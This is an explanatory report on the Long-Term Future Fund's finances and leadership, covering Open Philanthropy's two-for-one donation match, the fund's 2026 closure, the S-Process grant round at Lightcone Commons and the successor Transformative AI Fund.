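He also expected to reject good projects. Unless donations rose, he thought the LTFF would be about $640,000 a month short of what it needed to fund the projects it believed someone should fund, even with the match. Some of these applications would meet other grantmakers' funding bars, so the managers might refer applicants to them. Applicants whom nobody else funded would get no grant as an immediate result of the LTFF becoming more independent.

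The separation also meant that EA Funds had to replace two chairs, when it had already struggled to recruit fund managers. Parikh blamed the difficulty on a shortage of people with grantmaking experience and a lack of senior staff at EA Funds to manage new recruits. Many good candidates also had other valuable work to do, and some feared that a close association with effective altruism would limit their careers. Bergal added that she hadn't been very persuasive when asking people doing good research to join, because she wasn't convinced they should take on fund work as well.

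Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, welcomed the separation in a comment on Bergal's post but thought the fund should also look for managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. In her experience, busy part-time managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions. This made it easier to fund effective altruists and rationalists than promising strangers, and separating from Open Philanthropy would do little to change that.

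Bergal was sceptical of lowering the standard for managers. Weaker evaluators sometimes missed important considerations, and she felt she had to read the full applications herself because she could not tell when to trust their summaries. She was fairly confident that less able managers would make worse grants, but acknowledged that faster decisions might be worth some loss of quality.

### The search for a new chair

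The chair's job had grown with the LTFF. When Bergal joined, the chair was a fund manager who also assigned applications. The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, and by the end Bergal felt she was "half-heartedly managing a small team". She listed a full-time chair as one possible remedy.

In September the managers still hoped to find a successor before Bergal left. The advertisement went up on 5 October, and she was due to leave that month. It offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year for someone to lead strategy, fundraising and grant evaluation, starting with a three-month trial. Zhang estimated that a good chair could add $500,000 to $5 million of value a year.

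The advertisement described the LTFF as a source of some "worldview diversification away from Open Phil", but it also stated a strong preference for a chair who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. One reader worried that this would keep funding concentrated there just as EA Funds was supposed to be moving away from Open Philanthropy. Parikh replied that the other full-time staff and many fund managers worked in Berkeley, and that they found working in person very useful.

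EA Funds moved the deadline from 23 October to 17 November. Four days after the new deadline, it had evaluated the first batch but had not finished hiring, and it was still accepting late applications. At the EAIF, Parikh became interim chair because he wanted to reconsider the fund's strategy before recruiting anyone.

The LTFF seems never to have found a permanent full-time chair. In December 2025 a reader of the advertisement asked what had happened and guessed that the fund had decided not to hire anyone. EA Funds' undated *We are currently hiring for the following roles* lists the position among "resolved or inactive" searches, which could mean either that someone was hired or that no one was. But according to the merger announcement, all of EA Funds had only two full-time employees in spring 2025.

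The next attempt came after EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in mid-2025. CEA advertised for a full-time Head of the LTFF who would develop a new strategy and, by default, rename the fund. In April 2026 the new director of EA Funds wrote that the search was still under way. The director called the need for full-time leadership "a very obvious lesson" and pointed to the Animal Welfare Fund, which had grown from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million in a little over a year under a full-time leader.

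By then the LTFF had probably gone two and a half years without the leader it had advertised for. Four months later its managers stepped back and closed the fund, and Lowe Lundin took charge of the new Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds presented as a distinct fund with a new team.

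## How did the two-for-one match work, and did it bring in other donors?

Open Philanthropy offered the LTFF two dollars for every dollar other people gave, and donors used up the $3.5 million offer in less than five months. They gave at about three times the rate EA Funds had expected. The match probably explains only part of the difference, because EA Funds was also telling donors that it was badly short of money. Nobody has published how many of these donors were new.

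### The terms

The offer ran for six months from 2 August 2023. The LTFF and the EAIF could each receive up to $3.5 million, provided they kept operating broadly as before.

Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from the largest donors. Under the terms that EA Funds published, a gift didn't count if the funder gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and the reduction of existential risk. Zabel explained that matching such gifts might make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors, and she intended the opposite. The funds could still accept these gifts without a match.

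Parikh expected the LTFF to receive $120,000 a month in ordinary donations. The match would add two dollars for every dollar donated, bringing the total to $360,000 a month, $640,000 short of the $1 million its managers wanted to spend. He calculated that another $213,000 a month in donations, once matched, would close the gap.

Parikh overlooked the $3.5 million limit in his calculation. If donors had given $333,000 a month, they would have exhausted the match about three weeks before it expired. Over the six months they would have given $2 million, and with $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy the LTFF would have had $5.5 million instead of the $6 million it wanted. To reach its goal, it needed $2.5 million from donors, or about $297,000 a month more than he expected.

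The fund would still rely on Open Philanthropy for two-thirds of the money raised through the match, but other donors now decided how much Open Philanthropy gave. For every dollar those donors withheld, the fund would lose that dollar and two more from Open Philanthropy, so its managers had a strong reason to care about their opinion.

### Where an extra $100,000 goes

Someone who gives the LTFF $100,000 presumably wants it to have $100,000 more to spend. But if Open Philanthropy gives less in response, the gift has partly replaced Open Philanthropy's money and is fungible to that extent.

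Suppose Open Philanthropy has a set budget for longtermist grants and, as Zabel expected, gives any money it doesn't give to the LTFF to other projects in that budget. An extra $100,000 from an outside donor then has the following effects.

| Arrangement | Change in the LTFF's money | Change in Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | +$100,000 | none |
| Top-up to a target | none | +$100,000 |
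| Two-for-one match, below the limit | +$300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Two-for-one match, above the limit | +$100,000 | none |

With a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy pays the same amount however much other donors give, so their gifts are not fungible. With a top-up, their gifts are completely fungible. The $4 million that the LTFF received from two institutions at the end of 2021 was probably a top-up. The match has the opposite effect to a top-up, because each gift draws money away from Open Philanthropy's other grants and into the LTFF.

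The two columns add up to $100,000 in every row. The match could direct more money to the LTFF, but it could increase total funding for longtermist projects only if people gave more because of it.

Open Philanthropy's earlier grants may not have met the ideal in the first row. In their fundraising appeal at the end of August, Linch Zhang and Parikh (2023) wrote that an extra dollar raised could previously have led Open Philanthropy to grant a dollar less. A grant fixed for one year can still work as a top-up over several years if the funder checks how much the fund has raised before deciding on the next grant.

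How good the match was for a donor depended on what the donor thought of Open Philanthropy's other grants. If a dollar of those grants does v times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF, a matched dollar does as much good as 3 − 2v unmatched dollars. Zhang gave two examples in the comments on EA Funds' appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. Each donated dollar would be worth $1.20 to a donor who valued Open Philanthropy's dollars at 90 percent of the LTFF's, and $2.80 to a donor who valued them at 10 percent.

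By the same formula, the match adds nothing if the LTFF's grants and Open Philanthropy's other grants are equally good. If Open Philanthropy's other grants are one and a half times as good, the donation achieves nothing overall, and if they are better still, it does harm by the donor's own standards. The match therefore made the LTFF more attractive only to people who preferred the fund's judgment to Open Philanthropy's, which suited Zabel's aim of amplifying outsiders who liked the funds.

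Zhang was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would keep whatever other donors failed to claim, whereas some charities advertise matches that the large donor would have paid anyway. But on the LTFF's page on Manifund, a donation platform, he warned that the match could multiply a donation's altruistic value by much less than three, because the matching money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget and not from Dustin Moskovitz's personal spending.

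Parikh was more optimistic. He took the match and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants as some evidence that it thought giving to EA Funds was better than its other options. Zhang replied that the size of the difference mattered more than its direction, which seems right. If Open Philanthropy thought the LTFF was only slightly better than its alternatives, the match would have been worth little more than an ordinary donation.

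### The autumn appeal

Zhang and Parikh asked the public for about $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the EAIF, this time taking into account the limit on Open Philanthropy's match. The LTFF wanted $6 million for grants and $200,000 towards its share of the cost of running EA Funds, and Open Philanthropy would pay at most $3.5 million of this. Donors would have to give the last $950,000 or so without a match.

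They mainly argued that the need was urgent, because many MATS participants had just applied for money to continue their research and could not wait long for an answer. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of anything beyond $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had just evaluated, but the LTFF was on track to fund far fewer.

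The appeal also said that Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84 percent of the EAIF's. The LTFF's payout report had put the LTFF's share at about 45 percent. In a footnote, Zhang and Parikh put donations to the LTFF that year at $7.4 million, less than it gave away, so "funding" probably meant income rather than spending. Forty percent of $7.4 million is about $3 million, close to the $2.58 million grant Open Philanthropy made to the LTFF at the end of 2021.

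Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, when the match would be over. One reader found the first comparison implausible and suggested that the LTFF could borrow against the donations it expected in December, or pay its grantees in instalments. The reader also offered to donate immediately if the LTFF would pass on 120 percent of the sum to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in December, but noted that this would seem to abuse the match. The LTFF would have claimed two dollars from Open Philanthropy for each dollar of what was really a loan. Zhang said he might come back to the offer if the fund was still very short of money on 20 September.

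By 13 September, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and promises that Zhang considered extremely credible, and the EAIF had raised about $500,000. With the match, the LTFF could spend about $550,000 a month for six months. Zhang no longer considered either fund very short of money for that period, though both could still make good use of more.

| | LTFF | EAIF |
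|---|---|---|
| Expected donations per month | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Raised by 13 September 2023 | about $1.1 million | about $500,000 |
| Match claimed by 21 December 2023 | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Donations needed to claim that much | $1.75 million | $650,000 |
| Compared with expected donations by that date | about 3.1 times | about 2.1 times |

The LTFF filled its match by 21 December, almost six weeks before the deadline at the end of January. Zhang expected that the EAIF would not reach its matching limit, so he suggested that donors with no preference between the two funds should now choose the EAIF, if they thought its grants were better than Open Philanthropy's.

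Donors gave or promised the LTFF $1.1 million in the first six weeks and the remaining $650,000 over the next fourteen. The later pace was about $200,000 a month, still above the $120,000 Parikh had expected, but that period included much of December, when donations usually rise.

### Was the December grant the match?

Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists a $5,026,513 award for December 2023, which is about the right size to be the match payment. The two funds had earned a combined $4.8 million by 21 December. Late gifts to the EAIF, operating expenses or both could account for the remaining $226,513.

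The award's uneven amount is also consistent with a match, since the size of a match depends on how much donors give. The shared awards of February and May 2023 were round sums, as a grantmaker would choose for a fixed budget. No other known award could have paid for the match, because the May award came before the offer and the next award after this one, in January 2025, was only for operating expenses.

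Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy mentions the match when describing the December award, so it is not certain that this award was the match payment. It is much clearer that Open Philanthropy paid the match, because Zhang later reported on the Manifund page that the LTFF had received it in full and had given it all out to projects.

### Who the donors were

EA Funds has not published a list of the donors whose gifts counted toward the match. Its public dashboard covers individuals who gave through Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate a share of their income and handles many donations to EA Funds. In the comments on Ricardo's *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, staff explained that the dashboard leaves out institutions and that some of the largest individual donors give by other routes. A first-time donor of $50,000 might therefore not appear there.

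Ricardo found that private donations on the dashboard were lower in 2023 than in any of the three previous years, but he collected his data in early December, before most year-end gifts arrived. This suggests that the match did more to slow or interrupt a decline in giving than to create a much larger group of donors, but the evidence is weak because the data leave out some donation routes.

The few donors who publicly explained their donations were mostly close to the field. Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager, had a budget from Manifund to distribute as he saw fit. He kept some of it for exceptional opportunities and gave the rest to the LTFF. His main reservation was that Manifund had wanted to spread decisions among more people, and giving the money to an established grantmaker partly defeated that purpose. His donation also presumably left less money for some other project.

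Adrià Garriga-Alonso set up a monthly donation after reading the appeal, then decided to give $13,300 at once because the need was urgent. Zhang thought other regular donors had also given earlier than planned. These gifts helped the LTFF when it was short of money and drew funds from Open Philanthropy before the deadline, but they would have reduced what the same people gave later.

At least one possible large donor stayed away, even though the match would have tripled their gift. A commenter on the forum LessWrong said they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't suspected that money for AI safety helped to make AI more capable. That would have been about a fifth of the donations the LTFF needed to fill its match.

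The biggest traceable outside gift came from Jaan Tallinn, who had already given twice in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced $564,000 from him in the second half of the year, and another $197,659 through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. These gifts bring his total to about $2.85 million.

Tallinn's gift probably fell outside the match. The round came to $21.29 million, including about $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, so Tallinn gave about $19.7 million. Less than $300,000 in other grants that year would have taken him over Open Philanthropy's $20 million limit. If his gift didn't count, outside donors provided at least $2.5 million, close to what the appeal had asked for. If it did count, everyone else may have given only about $1 million of the $1.75 million needed.

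### Did the match cause the giving?

Five donors explained on Manifund why they gave, and two of them mentioned the match. Callum McDougall called it an additional reason to donate, and Anton Makiievskyi said he would keep giving while it lasted because it was "too good of a deal". Hubinger and another donor cited the LTFF's shortage of money instead, and the fifth praised the fund's past grants.

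The effects of the shortage and the match on donations are hard to separate, since both arose partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped promising a fixed amount. This left a gap that Zhang and Parikh could show to donors. Some people may have given because the guaranteed money was gone and they didn't want good projects to fail, whether Open Philanthropy added two dollars or one.

The EAIF had the same match, deadline and appeal. Its donations roughly doubled compared with what Parikh had expected, while the LTFF's tripled, so the offer alone can't explain the difference. Donors may have preferred AI safety to projects that build the effective altruism community, particularly after FTX. The LTFF had also published examples of what it would fund with more money, which the EAIF had not yet done.

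Judging by Zhang's forecast, the August appeal seems to have affected when people gave more than how much they gave. He expected that without the appeal, the LTFF would receive about $100,000 a month until an ordinary fundraising post in November, then $1 million to $2 million in year-end donations. Its actual donations by 21 December were within that range. But he assumed that the match would be available either way, so his forecast is little help in estimating what donors would have done if the fund had received another fixed grant instead.

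*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) gives a rough idea of how much a match by itself affects giving. In August 2005, a liberal American charity sent a letter to 50,083 of its past donors. Karlan and List randomly chose a third of them to get an ordinary letter. The others got the same letter with an added paragraph saying that a fellow member would match their donation, at a randomly chosen rate of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. Karlan and List also varied the maximum size of the match and the example donation, but neither had much effect.

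| Offer | Letters | Recipients who gave | Donated per letter, excluding the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16,687 | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| One-for-one | 11,133 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| Two-for-one | 11,134 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| Three-for-one | 11,129 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Mentioning any match raised donations per letter by 19 percent and the chance of giving by 22 percent. The average gift hardly changed, so the extra money came from more people giving. The differences between the three match rates were small enough to be due to chance.

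If LTFF donors had responded in the same way, a match would have added about $137,000 to the $720,000 expected over six months. The actual increase was over $1 million. Either LTFF donors responded far more strongly to the match than the people who got the letters, or most of the increase came from something else, such as the appeal, a few large gifts or growing interest in AI.

Both are possible, because the two groups of donors were very different. The typical gift in the experiment was about $45, and Karlan and List excluded anyone who had ever given the charity more than $1,000. A few such donors could have decided the outcome for the LTFF. Its donors were also unusually likely to do the kind of calculation Zhang described, and anyone who thought poorly of Open Philanthropy's other grants had good reason to care about the match rate. Even within the experiment, the match raised donations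 per letter by 55 percent in states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004 but barely changed them in the others.

All the recipients had given to the charity before, so the experiment can't show whether a match attracts new donors. A follow-up, *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), found that active supporters tended to respond well to a match, while lapsed donors either ignored it or gave less. The LTFF's donations had been falling for a year when its match began, so it probably had many lapsed donors, whom a match might not win back.

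If the finding about match rates applies here, a one-for-one match would have brought in the same $1.75 million from donors. Open Philanthropy would have paid half as much and supplied half of the combined total instead of two-thirds, but the LTFF would have had $1.75 million less for grants. The higher rate makes more sense as support for the fund during the transition than as a way to attract donors.

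Karlan and List compared offering a match to having no large gift at all, whereas Open Philanthropy's usual alternative to a match was a fixed grant. They describe an earlier experiment by Daniel Rondeau and List that is closer to this choice. In 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, announcing an unconditional gift worked well and announcing a one-for-one match worked less well, though the estimates were imprecise. They also cite Stephan Meier's study in Zurich, which found that students offered a match gave less in the long run than students who weren't.

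## Who paid after the match, and why did the fund close in 2026?

The LTFF kept making grants for two and a half years after the match ended in January 2024, apparently without further grants from Open Philanthropy. Its managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). They did not cite a lack of money as a reason, and the fund still had about $3.7 million, enough for three years of grants at its 2025 pace.

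### The money after the match

After December 2023, Open Philanthropy's known grants to EA Funds paid only for operations, so the LTFF had to find other donors for its grants.

We can roughly estimate how much those donors gave. Subtracting the grants made between November 2020 and March 2024 from EA Funds' lifetime total of just under $35 million leaves about $12.7 million. If the LTFF spent no more per year before November 2020 than the $1.4 million it spent in 2020, its early years account for at most $5.3 million of that, so at least $7.4 million went out between April 2024 and August 2026. Only $1.2 million of this was granted in 2025. Most of the rest probably went out in 2024, since the fund had been spending about $0.5 million a month until that March.

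Including the $3.7 million left at the end, the LTFF had at least $11 million to spend or keep over this period. It perhaps already had $3 million at the end of March 2024, judging by its reserve in July 2023, the money it raised during the match and its spending in between. New donations would then come to around $8 million, or $280,000 a month. This estimate rests on several guesses and could easily be off by $2 million either way. Even the low end, about $210,000 a month, is well above the $120,000 a month in ordinary donations that Parikh had expected in 2023, but far below the $1 million a month that the managers had wanted to spend.

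One regular source was Giving What We Can, which runs a pooled fund for global catastrophic risks. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can had relied on only two grantmakers to spend this money since 2023, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, planned to send half the money to Longview's fund, so the other half presumably went to the LTFF.

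Longview received $1.5 million for its fund from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That total was more than the LTFF gave away that year. But to spend $1 million a month, a fund would need more than 17,000 such donors a year, or a few very large ones.

The LTFF's managers had also set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which makes grants almost entirely for AI safety. Parikh headed the LTFF and was also the ARM Fund's managing director. By August 2026, the two funds each had about $2 million to put into a shared grant round. The ARM Fund may have drawn some money and working time away from the LTFF, although donors who only wanted to support AI work might not have given to the LTFF anyway.

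A shortage of staff seems a more likely cause of the LTFF's fall to 20 grants in 2025 than a shortage of money. The fund still had no full-time leader, and it had unspent cash unless most of the final $3.7 million arrived in 2026.

### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh explained the closure on behalf of EA Funds, but said the other managers might not share all his reasons. When the LTFF opened, few other funders made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several had large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding, and new funders were asking Parikh's team for advice. They expected employees of AI companies to give away billions of dollars.

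Coefficient Giving staff had argued that the field's main bottleneck was a shortage of grantmakers. Parikh was less convinced, because he thought hours of evaluation mattered less than people's ability to notice important considerations that others underrated and act on them quickly.

He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this ability. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and usually need many years of experience to understand any one area deeply. Without that understanding, it is hard to be confident enough to back a promising idea that others look down on. Past commitments to the community also make it harder for them to change their minds.

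But Parikh accepted that small grants like the LTFF's benefited from people who could concentrate on them, particularly because someone has to get through the applications and coordinate with the operations team, a job he did not want himself.

By then, EA Funds had decided that its funds needed full-time leaders, and the Animal Welfare Fund's growth is some evidence for that. But Parikh's claim was about the quality of the grantmaker's ideas. Nobody has compared the results of grants chosen by part-time and full-time managers at these funds.

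The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing donors' money, and some of his colleagues planned to keep making grants part-time there or through the ARM Fund.

### Friction with the host

Parikh's remaining reason concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds had rejoined CEA about a year before the closure. CEA still hosts the LTFF's successor, as the donor page *Transformative AI Fund* confirms.

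Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, but the ones that excited Parikh most tended to create the most legal risk. He mentioned grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Some could also have harmed the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. These riskier grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh wrote that he had found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

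This suggests that a host's power over a fund can matter even if the host never uses it, which Zhang had left open in 2023. Parikh gave no example of CEA rejecting a grant he wanted to make. He described narrowing his own choices in advance, which would not appear in a list of rejected grants.

He called CEA's caution a reasonable tradeoff for CEA to make, but not one he wanted to make himself, and he believed the other managers felt similarly. In a footnote, he added that the successor could still make grants of this kind, and that EA Funds and CEA were working on ways to handle them more easily.

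Parikh's account of this friction is evidence that CEA, as the fund's host, limited the fund's choices, but it gives little reason to think that CEA was passing on Coefficient Giving's preferences. Coefficient Giving funds CEA, so CEA has a reason to care about its opinion. However, Parikh didn't mention Coefficient Giving when he described the problem, and a charity that pays individuals and for-profit companies faces legal complications whoever funds it.

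EA Funds could have kept the LTFF open under new managers. Parikh thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that donors had trusted those people to spend their donations. A new team using the old name would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned.

### What happened to the remaining $3.7 million

The managers kept control of three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million. They gave the rest, about $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day.

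Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, which listed about $2 million from the LTFF for its first grant round. That would leave about $0.8 million for people who had already applied to the LTFF in the usual way. Lowe Lundin, the head of the new fund, could recommend projects, but the outgoing managers would make the final decisions.

Parikh thought this plan respected donors' wishes, because the managers they had trusted would still decide where most of the money went. It also meant the managers could spend everything before they finished without lowering their funding bar much.

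Habryka's team imported almost all current LTFF applications that applicants had agreed to share with other funders. Applicants did not have to apply again, and they might also attract money from other donors in the round, who could now read applications that only the LTFF's managers had seen before.

### How the S-Process works

Lightcone Commons divides money using the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants had already used to distribute more than $100 million. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) says the "S" stands for "simulation". Participants can try out many ways of delegating decisions before they commit any money.

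A marginal value function is an evaluator's estimate of how much good one more dollar would do at a project. It normally falls as the project gets more money. For example, the first $40,000 might pay for a researcher's salary, and the next $40,000 for an assistant who is useful but not essential.

The software then sends each dollar of an evaluator's budget to the project where it would do the most good. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to Project Alpha at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to 6 points once Alpha has $40,000. The first dollar to Project Beta is worth 6 points. If the evaluator's budget is $40,000, Alpha gets all of it. If it is $60,000, Alpha gets the first $40,000, and the software divides the other $20,000 so that one more dollar would do equal good at either project.

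Funders can do the same exercise with evaluators. A funder might fund Alice's recommendations until the next project on her list looks no better than Bob's first choice, then split further money between the two. Funders who would rather choose projects themselves can rank them directly. Habryka suggested setting aside about 50 hours for that, compared with about 10 hours to choose evaluators the funder doesn't already know.

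When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. For example, if three funders giving away $10 million, $5 million and $2 million all want to support a project that needs $51,000, they contribute $30,000, $15,000 and $6,000. If the smallest funder thinks the project should get $71,000 and the others want to stop at $51,000, the smallest funder pays the extra $20,000 alone.

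Every funder can then see where the money would go. If one changes a budget or a ranking, the others can respond. The round ends only when every funder has approved their own final allocation. If their changes keep repeating in a cycle, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove someone from the round. Once the round ends, the funders have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't is barred from future rounds.

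The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in its version, the people making recommendations also vote on which topics to discuss. An evaluator who knows something damaging about a project can use these discussions to persuade others to lower their estimates.

Splitting the cost is meant to discourage donors from waiting for others to pay, which Lightcone Commons says is a common problem in charity. Unlike investors, who want to buy into a good company early, a donor does better by letting someone else pay and spending the saved money on something only that donor cares about. A shared round makes waiting harder because everyone decides at the same time.

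A funder could still leave a popular project off its list and hope that the others pay for it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that participants could game the system somewhat, but thought they couldn't do it without being obvious. He knew the process well from taking part in four SFF rounds, but he was also a paid evaluator in the new round and was encouraging funders to join it.

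The LTFF's applicants typically needed a few months' salary, and a funding round every three months is slow for them. Funders can therefore give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people grants a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. If the project wins nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder refills it.

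### Moskovitz's place in the first round

The funders included Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka published a tentative list when he launched the platform. Funders could still change their minds, so the shares below are approximate.

| Funder | Expected contribution | Share of the listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million | 41% |
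| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million | 21% |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million | 12% |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million | 8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million | 8% |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million | 8% |
| Two individual donors | about $0.3 million | 1% |

Moskovitz's $5 million mattered more than its share of the total suggests, because Tallinn would give his $10 million only if the other donors gave at least as much. Without Moskovitz, the others had promised about $9.3 million, so the round might have lost Tallinn's money too. The two anonymous donors might have covered the gap, since the amounts they promised were minimums.

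Moskovitz was helping to pay for the process, but the platform gives funders no veto over one another's grants. The evaluators were the main advisers, and none of the seven confirmed for the first round was listed as working for Coefficient Giving, the organisation that usually advises him. The seven included Parikh, Habryka, Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment.

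But the LTFF's money was partly fungible with his. In the $51,000 example above, the three largest budgets could belong to Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF. If the LTFF withdrew, Tallinn would pay $34,000 and Moskovitz $17,000, and the project would still be fully funded. So the LTFF's $6,000 would save the other two that much, which they could spend on projects further down their lists. The LTFF made the most difference when it supported a project the others didn't want to fund, or wanted to give a project more than they did.

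A different concern is that Habryka was an LTFF manager, ran Lightcone Commons, the platform that would distribute much of the fund's remaining money, and was one of the platform's evaluators. Lightcone Commons normally adds 5 percent to the cost of grants, 3 percent for itself and 2 percent for evaluators. It waived this fee for the LTFF, saving about $100,000 on $2 million.

One reader of the announcement approved of the fee waiver but said that fees were only part of the problem. The field is so small that many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of their funders. The platform could also benefit without charging a fee, because the LTFF's $2 million presumably counted towards the $10 million that Tallinn required. That doesn't mean the managers chose badly, since Habryka had helped build the software and a platform full of LTFF applications was an obvious place to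 spend LTFF money.

Applications for the round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka aimed to announce the grants by about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants and published a report on the round.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund keeps much of what the LTFF did. Anyone can apply at any time, and a typical grant is between $10,000 and $150,000. It focuses on technical AI safety, AI governance and work that supports them, such as training researchers. It will also consider projects on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and on how to make a future with advanced AI good as well as free of catastrophe. EA Funds expects these projects to be a small minority.

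The LTFF could pay for work on pandemics, but the new fund supports biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* advises people who doubt that AI will be especially transformative or dangerous to donate elsewhere.

The biggest change is in staffing. Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, works on the fund full-time, and EA Funds was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Loïc Watine has been director of EA Funds since January 2026, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser to the new fund. EA Funds hopes the new fund will grow as the Animal Welfare Fund has.

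The seed money would pay for about 21 grants of the LTFF's average size, so the fund needs more donors soon. EA Funds argued that the field would soon have plenty of money but too few organisations able to use it. It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Established organisations can absorb large grants, but someone has to fund organisations before they are established. EA Funds thought a first grant of $25,000 could decide whether a pilot project happened, and that dependable early money would persuade more people to leave safe jobs to try new projects.

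EA Funds cited the precedent of Coefficient Giving, which decided to raise its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money to arrive in future years. EA Funds wanted a similar surge for AI. This is a reasonable argument for funding new organisations early, but it doesn't show that this fund will choose them well. EA Funds asked readers to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, and promised the first before the end of 2026.

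### Giving What We Can's response

Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and recommended it to donors, but decided that this conclusion did not apply to the new fund, which has a different team and scope. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists the new fund as an option but doesn't recommend it. The organization plans to evaluate the fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to review.

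It considered the seed grant a positive signal, since the LTFF's managers could have spent that money themselves. The signal seems fairly weak, because the managers were leaving and wanted to spend the balance without lowering their standards much, and giving a quarter of it to a successor made that easier. They may well have thought highly of Lundin, but they had reason to support the new fund even if they were unsure about it.

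Longview was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund at about the same time. That fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, with contributions from over 2,000 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Donations already on their way through Giving What We Can could still be included in its last grant round if they arrived by 30 September 2026.

As a result, Giving What We Can lost both of the grantmakers it had relied on for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready for evaluation in 2026. Giving What We Can expected to finish that evaluation by December and look at others early the next year.

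Donations that Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026 would still go to the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, because both planned a final round of grants late in the year. The LTFF's last balance could therefore be slightly larger than $3.7 million. Giving What We Can might send part of later donations to the nuclear fund, and would hold the rest until it had finished its evaluations in 2027. If it still found no grantmaker it could rely on, its own research team would choose projects with expert advice.

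Small donors could still give immediately. Giving What We Can listed the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund and a fund run by Founders Pledge, but it had not yet evaluated any of them. Anyone who wanted a recommended fund for reducing AI risks had to wait until at least 2027.

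## Did the fund judge projects differently from Open Philanthropy?

The LTFF differed from Open Philanthropy mainly in which projects it looked at. Most of its stronger applicants had never applied to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had little time for small grants. There is much less evidence that the two funders disagreed about projects they had both examined. In 2021 and 2022, the LTFF's managers tried to be about as selective as Open Philanthropy.

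A list of grants does not show whether the LTFF disagreed with Open Philanthropy about a project or found one that Open Philanthropy had missed. Suppose the LTFF gives a researcher $40,000 and Open Philanthropy gives her nothing. Open Philanthropy may have read her proposal and thought it weak, or it may never have heard of her.

### Projects Open Philanthropy never examined

In 2023, Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy. In the discussion that Zhang hosted that September, she estimated that about 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to an Open Philanthropy programme. If the same rate held for the 263 grants the LTFF made in the year to March 2023, roughly 26 recipients had applied to both. Open Philanthropy also found grantees through its own contacts, so it may have known about some of the others.

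The low overlap is unsurprising because Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers and had no open call for technical AI safety research. Oliver Habryka guessed that if the LTFF's grantees had gone to Open Philanthropy instead, most would have waited many months for an answer or quickly heard that it had no time to evaluate them. He expected Open Philanthropy to suggest they try other funders, such as the LTFF.

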